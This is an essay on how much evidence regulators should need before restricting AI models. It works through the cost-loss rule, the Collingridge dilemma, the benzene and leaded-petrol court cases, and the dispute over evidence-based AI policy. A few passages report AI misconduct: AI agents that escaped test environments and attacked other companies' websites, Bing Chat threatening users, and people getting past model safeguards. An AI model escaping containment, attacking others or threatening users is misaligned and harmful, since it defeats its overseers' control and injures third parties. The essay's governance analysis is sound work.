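# Acting on Governance Questions Before the Quantities That Would Justify Action Can Be Measured

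## Evidence thresholds and deep uncertainty

Authorities that regulate drugs, chemicals, mergers or aircraft usually need evidence before they may restrict anything. The law sets an evidentiary threshold, which is what someone must show, and how convincingly, before an authority may act. When a harm is familiar and has been counted, the threshold is mostly a technical matter. It becomes the centre of the dispute when the harm has not happened and could be very large, and nobody can say how likely it is.

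In 2025, several developers tested new AI models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than thirty countries and international organisations. Suppose a government agency sees such a test result a week before release. Nobody has been harmed, and the testers cannot say whether the chance of a disaster is one in ten or one in a million. The agency has to decide whether to stop the release, and waiting past the week would amount to allowing it.

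Governments have begun to face this choice. In June 2026 the United States, citing national security, put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complained that the government had given it no specific details of the concern (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*). By 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

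### The parts of a threshold

An evidentiary threshold has three parts, and each of them can decide the agency's case.

One part of an evidence threshold is what someone must show. The law might require evidence of an actual injury, an attempted misuse, or only a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, whether or not it has done so. The law might also accept a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure. The usual proxy for a model's capability is the amount of computation used to train it.

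Another part is the standard of proof, or how convincing the evidence must be. "More likely than not" is a common standard, and "cannot be ruled out" is a far weaker one.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so it matters most in cases like the one above, where the testers can't settle the question. Given the same test result, the release goes ahead if the agency must prove that the model would help a novice build a weapon, and stops if the developer must prove that it would not.

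Any threshold will produce mistakes. A false positive is action against something that would have done no serious harm, and a false negative is a failure to act against something that then does serious harm. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and only better evidence reduces both.

### A rule for when the odds are known

There is a standard rule for making this trade, and it comes from weather forecasting. Take a decision-maker who can pay a cost C now to avert a loss L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs L if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, which comes to p × L on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

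p > C/L

Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, calls C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, a critical ratio and says the forecast user should pay for protection when the probability of the event is above it. *Predictability and economic value* traces the idea to Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on a road as an example of an event to guard against. American negligence law has a similar rule in Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its size.

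Suppose acting causes a loss C of 1, and the harm it would prevent is a loss L of 100 in the same unit. The agency should act when the probability of harm is above 1 per cent. At 3 per cent, doing nothing causes an average loss of 3, compared with 1 for acting. At 0.5 per cent, the average loss from doing nothing falls to 0.5, so the agency should leave the product alone.

Officials may find the rule hard to defend in public because following it can mean restricting many harmless products. Suppose a hundred unrelated products each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. An agency that spends 100 to restrict them all averts, on average, two losses worth 200 in total, for an expected net gain of 100. But about ninety-eight of those products would have harmed nobody, and their manufacturers can truthfully say so.

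Under the same rule, each standard of proof implies a ratio between the loss and the cost of preventing it. A false positive wastes C, and a false negative loses L minus the C that the agency saved by not acting. These amounts are equal only when L is twice C, which puts the threshold C/L at 50 per cent, or "more likely than not". An authority that must show a catastrophe to be more likely than not is therefore using a standard suited to losses about twice the cost of prevention. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold should be 1 per cent, so that standard is fifty times too strict.

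This calculation assumes that the action would prevent the whole loss. If a restriction would avert only half of it, for instance because a rival model is available elsewhere, the agency has to compare C with half of L, and the threshold in the example doubles to 2 per cent. C must also include all the benefits lost because of the restriction, such as research that the model would have sped up.

### When nobody knows the odds

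Forecast users can apply the rule because they have the numbers it requires. Thompson took the probabilities from records that forecasters kept to check their own accuracy, and the losses from a survey of farms and businesses, some of which looked up the figures in their accounts. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss and who therefore acts whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. After a season of forecasts, that user can check whether the policy saved money.

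The agency with the AI model has no record of past cases. Its advisers will disagree about p. They will also disagree about L, because one has in mind a contained outbreak and another a pandemic. The table shows the average loss from not acting under six combinations of p and L, with the cost of acting fixed at 1.

| Probability of harm | Loss put at 100 | Loss put at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02: do not act | 2: act |
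| 0.5% | 0.5: do not act | 50: act |
| 5% | 5: act | 500: act |

The answer depends on who chooses the inputs. The range in the table is also modest. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Knight wrote that a measurable chance is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", since people can plan around it. An insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn, but knows roughly how many will and sets premiums accordingly.

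Deep uncertainty is broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. The biological weapons case has all three problems. Advisers disagree about the model because it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders someone who already has good instructions, and they have no agreed probabilities. Even if they knew every fact, they could disagree about how to weigh a small chance of mass death against the near certainty of losing a useful tool.

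Bayesians reply that a probability is always available, because it is only a degree of belief, and that a decision-maker who declines to state one still behaves as if it had one. An agency that waits when C/L is 1 per cent, for example, is acting as though p were below 1 per cent. They are right about consistency, but their view helps less with thresholds, because an authority has to justify its action to a court, a legislature and the company it restricts. A sincere guess of 2 per cent gives none of them a reason to prefer it to the company's sincere guess of 0.02 per cent.

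Another option is to ignore probabilities. Thompson describes a "mini-max" strategy, which minimises the largest possible loss and suits a business with too little capital to survive a run of bad luck. In the running example, the largest possible loss is 1 if the agency acts and 100 if it does not, so it acts whatever the value of p. The strategy's flaw is that it treats a harm with a probability of one in ten the same as one with a probability of one in ten billion, so anyone can trigger action by describing a catastrophe.

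A more workable approach is to look for measures that do tolerably well across many possible futures, without ranking the futures by likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need this approach for AI because ordinary risk planning leaves out the cases that matter. They point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years off and risks with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Ranking by likelihood can also mislead governments about the risks it includes. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not account for the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked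 near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They treat the ranking as tentative because nobody rated any item more than twice. A larger limit here is that preparing a response mostly uses the state's own time and money, while stopping a release puts the burden on somebody else, who will ask for a justification. The agency then has to decide again how much evidence is enough.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

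Waiting for better evidence about a technology can make it harder to control. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in 1980, and Genus and Stirling (2018) quote his formulation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in the life of a technology, when society could still control it, too little is known about its harmful consequences to warrant control. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". By then firms have built on the technology and people have arranged their work around it, and both will defend it.

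Whether early knowledge is enough to "warrant" control in that argument depends on how much knowledge the law demands, so the early half of the dilemma depends partly on the technology and partly on the legal threshold. Collingridge's own remedies were to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that society can correct after finding a mistake, rather than to change the threshold. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected these remedies, which make the value of reversible choices part of the problem from the start.

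The dilemma has also been less of an obstacle in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. Some risks were easy to understand even where the technology was new, because the harm came from familiar pollutants. Others, such as those of nuclear power and civil aviation, were hard to calculate, but the plants were few or the designs standard, the operators were competent, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. In the early 1970s biologists paused the first experiments in recombining DNA, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article acknowledges that nobody can tell whether cases of this last kind turned out well because of good management or luck.

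AI is on the article's other list, among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities and rules tend to miss the ones they are meant for. That seems right for AI as a whole, but frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are a partial exception. Developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it and a regulator can identify them, much as with reactors. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can then recall the model.

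Bengio and colleagues describe the AI version of the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that control would be hard at the late stage. With AI, another worry is that the evidence may never catch up, because companies are already selling the next generation of models by the time researchers understand the current one.

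The delay has several causes, which need different remedies. Developers know things about their training data and internal tests that outsiders do not, and a disclosure law could narrow that gap. Legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month, and a legislature could reduce this lag by delegating decisions. But performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and legislation cannot solve this problem because scientists do not yet know how to make the necessary measurements.

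### Five positions

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave open which of the two dangers a government should accept. Regulators in other fields have had to choose, and they have taken four approaches, to which AI policy adds a fifth. An authority can wait until someone has shown a significant risk, as American workplace safety law requires. It can act on plausible harm, as some environmental laws allow. It can move in steps, as drug regulators do when they investigate an early signal, then warn, then restrict. It can act on a forecast, as competition authorities do when they block a merger because of its expected effect on a market. Or it can fix its triggers in advance, so that everyone knows before the test which result will bring which response. AI developers have adopted this last approach in voluntary commitments, and lawmakers have begun to use it.

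These positions differ largely on three questions. The first is whether restricting needlessly or acting too late is the worse error. People who favour waiting tend to think that needless restrictions are expensive and hard to remove, while people who favour precaution tend to think that the worst harms are permanent. The second is whether anyone can measure a dangerous capability before it causes harm. This matters most for advance triggers, because a trigger tied to a test is useless if the test misses the capability. The third is whether the agency or the developer bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive, and whether a restriction imposed on thin evidence should expire by a set date unless someone produces more evidence.

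## The case for waiting until a significant risk is shown

People who want to wait for a demonstrated risk usually accept that the harm could be large, but they object to writing rules before anyone knows how it would happen. In the case of biological weapons, lawmakers might restrict a model because they assume the danger lies in the instructions it gives. If an attacker's real difficulty is getting the materials, the restriction would impose a substantial burden and still leave suppliers free to sell them.

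*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a chartered engineer, presents a recent version of the argument. It raises the concern that uncertainty could be used to justify restrictions, which would then prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty.

Early rules may also favour the companies that dominate a market. Existing industries are organised and can lobby, while the people who would benefit from a product that doesn't exist yet don't know who they are. A company with a legal department can also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new competitor can. C, the cost of acting, also includes applications that nobody develops and investment that goes elsewhere, which an agency can easily overlook because they are hard to observe.

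Repealing a rule may not undo the damage it caused. Engineers design systems around a rule while the technology is young, and prof serious thinks revising the rule may be much easier than reversing its technical effects. Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change once people have built on them, and the same worry applies to regulations.

How far these worries apply depends on the rule. A ban on building or testing a model would stop people from learning about it. A rule that delays release but allows testing would cut off only the evidence that comes from ordinary use. A rule confined to the largest developers would do little to keep small ones out. The essay gives no example of an early safety rule that did this kind of damage. A 1970s dispute over a chemical is the best place to find a worked-out case.

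### The Benzene decision

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. Health officials thought this was low enough to prevent the blood disorders then known to follow heavy exposure. By 1976 OSHA's research arm considered it proven that benzene also causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

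OSHA had no dose-response curve, which would show how the rate of disease changes with exposure. Nearly all the evidence on leukaemia came from exposures well above 10 ppm. The exception, a Dow Chemical study, found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because they had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure, and all three who died had probably worked with other suspect chemicals.

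OSHA filled the gap with a general policy. For any substance known to cause cancer, it assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as firms could achieve and afford. An industry witness used a dose-response curve to estimate that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA answered that the data could not support such a curve, and that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit anyway. It estimated that employers would need to spend $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. The new limit would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

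The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Stevens (1980) wrote the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, for a plurality of four justices. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The plurality reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. It concluded that before issuing a standard, OSHA had to find that existing conditions posed a "significant risk" and that a change would reduce it.

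Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show, on substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented a significant risk. As examples, he said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and he left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line.

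This test is milder than it sounds, because "more likely than not" applies to the claim that the risk is significant, and a risk of one in a thousand can be significant. OSHA never had to show that any particular worker would probably fall ill, and an AI regulator under the same test would not have to show that a catastrophe was probable. But its advisers' estimates of the risk might run from 0.02 per cent to 5 per cent. If the line for significance were at 0.1 per cent, the regulator would struggle to show whether the true figure was probably above or below it.

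Stevens also left OSHA a good deal of room for caution. The agency did not need an exact probability or anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use assumptions that erred towards overprotection as long as reputable scientists supported them. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, which would protect unusually susceptible people and provide the evidence for a stricter limit later. Justice Powell, whose vote was needed for the result, added that OSHA could rely on expert opinion where no known method could quantify a risk, though he would also have made it weigh the costs. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason, which was that Congress had left the agency a choice that Congress should have made itself.

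The plurality required OSHA to find a significant risk rather than presume one. OSHA's research arm had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively concluded that 269 of them were proven. If showing that a substance causes cancer at some dose were enough, OSHA could impose the lowest feasible limit on every one of them, however small the risk at the doses workers actually received. Unlike the cost-loss rule, OSHA's policy set no probability below which the agency would not regulate a substance.

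Congress can set a different threshold. Stevens pointed to pesticide law, which makes manufacturers prove that their products are safe. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an appeals court had already let the Environmental Protection Agency act on inconclusive evidence under another statute.

Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the missing data would not be available soon. Leukaemia can take from two to more than twenty years to appear, nobody had monitored past exposures properly, and exposures near 10 ppm were too recent for their effects to show. Requiring OSHA to find a significant risk, he argued, would either paralyse it or push it into presenting guesses as estimates, while workers bore the risk. Stevens replied, it seems correctly, that OSHA had hardly tried to estimate the risk because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. Marshall himself thought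 the same limit might survive if OSHA reviewed the evidence again and found a significant risk using cautious assumptions.

### Benzene after 1980

Better data took seven years to arrive. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) used old air samples to estimate each worker's exposure, then compared the group's leukaemia deaths with the expected number. On a scale where 100 is the expected rate, the figure was 109 for workers with the least cumulative exposure and rose through 322 and 1,186 to 6,637 for those with the most. OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit the same year in *Benzene* (1987), and this time it remained in force.

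OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit of 1 ppm, according to The Synergist (2016), a magazine for workplace health specialists. Another estimate is half that. Both are well above the one in a thousand that the plurality had offered as an example of a significant risk. The plurality had rejected the 1 ppm limit and left in place one that was ten times higher.

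*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm from 1978 to 1987 will eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukaemia deaths. Some of these would have happened anyway, because a few hundred workers were exposed above the old limit.

These figures show roughly how much depended on the missing curve. Based on OSHA's estimates, the 1978 rule would have cost about $750 million over those nine years. The industry witness's curve implies that it would have prevented about three deaths, at $250 million each. The cost per death prevented would have been $25 million if the rule had prevented 30 deaths, and about $1.5 million if it had prevented 490. Someone could reasonably oppose the rule at $250 million per death and support it at $1.5 million, and in 1978 nobody could say which figure was right.

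The decision also affected other substances. In 1992 an appeals court rejected OSHA's limits for 428 of them at once. OSHA had estimated that the limits would together prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, but according to Environmental Law Reporter's (1992) summary of the ruling, it had not shown how serious the risk from each substance was. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop a standard between 1981 and 2010, and 19 years in one case. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) lists strict court review, extra procedures and shifting priorities among the causes.

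OSHA learned to meet the significant-risk test. By the time it regulated a form of chromium, OSHA (2006) could compare the risk with its published cancer estimates for several substances it had regulated since 1980. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected all five of industry's objections to a rule on silica.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

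The evidence on benzene improved because people kept breathing it and researchers could count the deaths. A regulator worried about a single AI catastrophe cannot expect evidence to accumulate this way, and most people who call for evidence-based AI policy do not ask regulators to wait until it does.

In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. By mid-2025 Bommasani's group had a fuller programme, in which governments would base policy on evidence and also use policy to produce it. Governments would encourage developers to test models before release and to bring in outside testers. They would make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They would also protect independent researchers, who can break a developer's terms of service and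 risk legal action when they bypass a model's safeguards to see how easily criminals could misuse it. The group wants to judge AI by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. In some cases it would have governments act on other parties, such as companies that sell biological materials.

The observatory proposed by prof serious would have technical staff with access to data on how people use AI. They would also collect reports of incidents and near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The observatory would have a direct route to bodies that could order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Test results and near misses could justify action before anyone was hurt, so the observatory might well intervene against a model a week before release.

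Bommasani's group wants to give lawmakers better information, partly through new duties on developers, but does not settle how much evidence a restriction should require. prof serious is warier of new rules and wants an authority that can restrict quickly, but does not specify what that authority would have to prove. This matters because an authority with OSHA's burden of proof would rarely be quick. It could act fast only if a legislature had already allowed it to act on less evidence, and the legislature would have to make that rule under uncertainty.

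*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the main reply to the 2024 article, argues that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they catch a model's openly offensive remarks more easily than its subtler biases. Rare failures may produce no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

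Much of the research also comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The group's 2025 proposals do list such ties.

Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and the climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

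These precedents show that an industry can use a call for evidence to stall. They don't show how often such a call is mistaken, because in all of them the danger turned out to be real. The benzene dispute is a less clear example. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reports that about three decades before the petroleum institute sued, its own review had concluded that the only absolutely safe concentration was zero. But industry witnesses at OSHA's hearings also accepted that only a limit of zero could protect every worker with certainty. They disputed whether the risk at low doses was large enough to matter.

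Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules would supply the missing information.

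Their fifteen goals are all of the second kind. Developers would register frontier models, describe their basic features and intended uses, assess their risks and commission outside assessments. They would also report on their plans for reducing risk, how people use the models after release, security, computing resources and any procedures for shutting a model down. Regulators would see these documents in full, the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'. The remaining goals are a government AI institute, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had met nine goals in full, and Britain and the United States had each met one.

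They favour legal duties over voluntary disclosure partly because lawyers warn companies against writing hazards down, in case an opponent uses the document in court. Their case is strongest for cheap measures such as registration, where a badly written rule would create some unnecessary paperwork. Outside risk assessments would cost more and could delay a release, although the largest developers have already promised many of these steps.

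All three camps therefore want more disclosure, incident reporting and outside access to models or data. A legislature could adopt much of this without deciding who is right about catastrophic risk. The camps disagree about limits on what a developer may build or release. Bommasani's group wants strong evidence before a sweeping restriction, while the other camp would restrict particular uses once tests or incidents revealed a problem. Casper and colleagues leave open when to impose substantive limits, but warn that a high threshold will keep missing certain risks. More information will not always settle the matter, as the inconclusive tests in the biological weapons case showed.

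### Newsom's veto and the return of the kill switch

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required developers, among other things, to build in a "kill switch" for shutting down certain systems in an emergency. In his veto message, which Casper and colleagues quote, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

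On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch after all. He also asked for recommendations on outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on the safety frameworks that state law already required, and wider reporting of incidents, including those in which developers lose control of a system. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he had spent the previous weeks trying to respond to several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites.

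Those attacks had real victims, but they were near misses compared with the catastrophes in the debate over SB 1047. They showed that an agent could get past its developer's containment, which makes a shutdown mechanism look more useful. They are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, one of the harms behind the public alarm, and nobody could derive a probability from them. The evidence on mass casualties, the specific point in the Lofgren letter, had barely changed. Newsom appears to have responded to a visible failure, the sort of evidence the proposed observatory would collect.

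Political pressure may also explain the change. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the alarm around them. The reversal was also partial, because the order created no power to shut anything down. It gave the agencies until 16 November to make recommendations, which could then be the basis for a special legislative session.

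## The case for precaution: laws that allow action on plausible harm

A legislature that wants an authority to act before anyone is harmed has to write that into the law, which often takes only a few words. The table lists four well-known legal wordings, from the weakest precaution to the strongest. The last column applies each to the AI model in the opening example, for which testing could not establish whether it would help a novice build a biological weapon.

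| Formula | Who must show what | Effect on the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| "May reasonably be anticipated to endanger" (US Clean Air Act) | The agency must explain why the evidence points to a danger, but need not prove harm | The agency could stop the release if it gave good reasons |
| Provisional measure (world trade rules on food safety and on animal and plant health) | The government must show that the evidence is too thin for a proper risk assessment, and that the available information supports the measure | The agency could stop the release for now, but would have to seek better evidence and review its decision |
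| Premarket approval (new drugs) | The maker must show that the product is safe enough | The developer could not release the model |
| Delaney Clause (US food additives) | The agency needs only a finding that the additive causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose | One positive test would bar the model, however small the risk |

Supporters of such laws argue that some harms can be proved only after the damage is widespread. Lead in petrol is a good test of that argument because judges examined the evidence closely while it was still inconclusive, and later research showed who was right.

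### Lead in petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. By the early 1970s about 90 per cent of petrol contained lead, and cars emitted about 200,000 tons of it a year. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but it was hard to show that exhaust fumes were harming anyone. People also took in lead from food, and many children swallowed it in flakes of old paint. Everybody breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give people large doses.

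The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall drafting the rule on lead as new employees who got the job mainly because nobody else was available. They had few published studies to support the rule.

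EPA based its case partly on a calculation of how much lead a man could absorb in a day. It treated 40 micrograms (µg) of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, and an old experiment suggested that a man who absorbed about 60 µg a day would reach it. Food supplied 20 to 30 µg. A man who breathed 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbed 30 per cent of the lead in it would get another 30 µg if each cubic metre contained 5 µg (20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30), as it did in parts of several large cities.

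Other evidence was mixed. One volunteer spent 160 days in a closed unit where researchers could separate the lead in his food from the lead in the air. The air contained 2 µg per cubic metre and supplied 28 per cent of the lead in his blood, but the study had only two subjects. A survey of seven cities found less lead in the blood of New Yorkers than of Philadelphians, although New York's air had more lead. EPA pointed out that diets varied and that within a city, people who breathed more lead tended to have more in their blood. It also suspected that children were swallowing street dust contaminated by exhaust. A scientist at Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, tested eight children thought to have high lead levels and found no sign that they had eaten such dust.

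The White House science office found EPA's position "unsupported by the evidence", and the health department wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol was harming the general public. In January 1973 EPA gave up trying to name a dangerous level of lead in the air and argued instead that reducing people's total exposure would be prudent. That November, under a court order to decide within thirty days, it required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

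### The dispute over "will endanger"

Ethyl and other companies sued. A panel of judges set the rule aside in 1974, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it ends up missing it. EPA could act on a "significant risk" of harm. Whether a risk was significant depended on both how likely the harm was and how severe it would be, so a lower probability could justify action when the harm would be worse.

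This is close to the cost-loss rule, under which the critical probability C/L falls as the loss L rises. Wright's account of danger leaves out C, the cost of acting, although he noted that EPA had ordered a gradual reduction and not a ban. He also compared the wording with another section of the Act, which at the time required proof of an actual adverse effect before EPA could list a pollutant for national air standards. Listing obliged every state to draw up plans and meet deadlines whatever the cost, so he thought it reasonable that Congress demanded firmer evidence there. By the same reasoning, a law could let an AI regulator order extra tests on weaker evidence than it would need to stop a release.

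Wright also allowed EPA to combine many inconclusive studies and use "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not to act on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges asked only whether the decision had a rational basis. Wright admitted that they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same evidence, so the statute permitted precaution but did not require it.

Judge Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had allowed EPA to act on speculation. Cars had burned leaded petrol for fifty years, he argued, so the best proof that it could do harm would be evidence that it already had. He wrote that all true risk assessment rests on facts, and he would have required EPA to show that petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. He also objected that EPA had relied on studies which the public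 never had a fair chance to criticise. One of them, a study of children in Newark, found no link between blood lead and traffic in May 1973 but found one that November, after the researchers added more children.

Judge MacKinnon, the fourth dissenter, agreed that the law was strongly precautionary but disagreed with the majority about how much evidence it required. He wanted a demonstrable factual basis for the danger and would have sent the rule back to EPA for another round of comments. Counting him, six of the nine judges accepted precaution in principle.

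Wilkey's argument from fifty years of use is a good one for an old product. Wright answered that lead emissions had been near their then-current levels for only fifteen to twenty years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. A new product has no such record, and a regulator who had to produce one could act only after the product was released.

### What the blood tests showed

A national survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell from 16 µg per decilitre to less than 10 between 1976 and 1980. Over the same period, the lead that refiners put into petrol fell from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000. Other studies found that lead in petrol and lead in blood both peaked in summer. Exposure from food and paint had stayed roughly constant, so neither could explain the pattern. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the court wrote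 that there had been "no firm evidence" of harm in 1973 but that there was now "compelling evidence" that petrol was a major cause of lead poisoning in young children. Judge Wilkey was on the three-judge panel and did not dissent.

EPA had underestimated the danger. By 1983 some studies had linked lower intelligence to levels of 10 to 15 µg, far below the 40 µg EPA had used as its warning level. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2010 that a later EPA review had concluded there was "no recognized safe level" of lead in children's blood. The median level in children aged five and under fell from 15 µg in the late 1970s to 1.4 µg in 2005–2006. *Measure B1*, a federal indicator of children's exposure, attributes the fall largely to the removal of lead from petrol.

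The predicted costs were also too high, at least according to the rule's drafters. Opponents had warned that as many as fifty refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson say that only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the lead rules.

Precaution was only partly responsible for the fall in lead emissions. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars had, so a separate EPA rule already required those cars to use unleaded petrol. Emissions would have fallen anyway as people replaced their old cars, and the health rule mainly sped up the decline. EPA was right about lead, but similarly weak evidence may often point to dangers that turn out to be small, and we can't estimate how often from one famous success.

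The case weakens prof serious's argument that restrictions prevent people from learning about a risk. Here the restriction produced the missing evidence, because researchers could watch blood lead levels fall as refiners used less lead. That was possible because leaded gasoline was already in wide use and EPA reduced the lead in steps. If a regulator stops an AI model before anyone has used it, researchers have no change in harm to measure, so prof serious's argument is stronger there.

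### The 1977 amendment and the greenhouse gas finding

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to support Wright's opinion. EPA may now control a fuel additive if, in the Administrator's judgment, it causes or contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. With this wording Congress settled several of the points in *Ethyl*, including rejecting Wilkey's view that the decision was purely factual ("judgment") and the companies' argument that lead from petrol had to be dangerous by itself ("contributes"). Congress put similar wording into the section on emissions from new cars, which later became the legal basis for American climate regulation.

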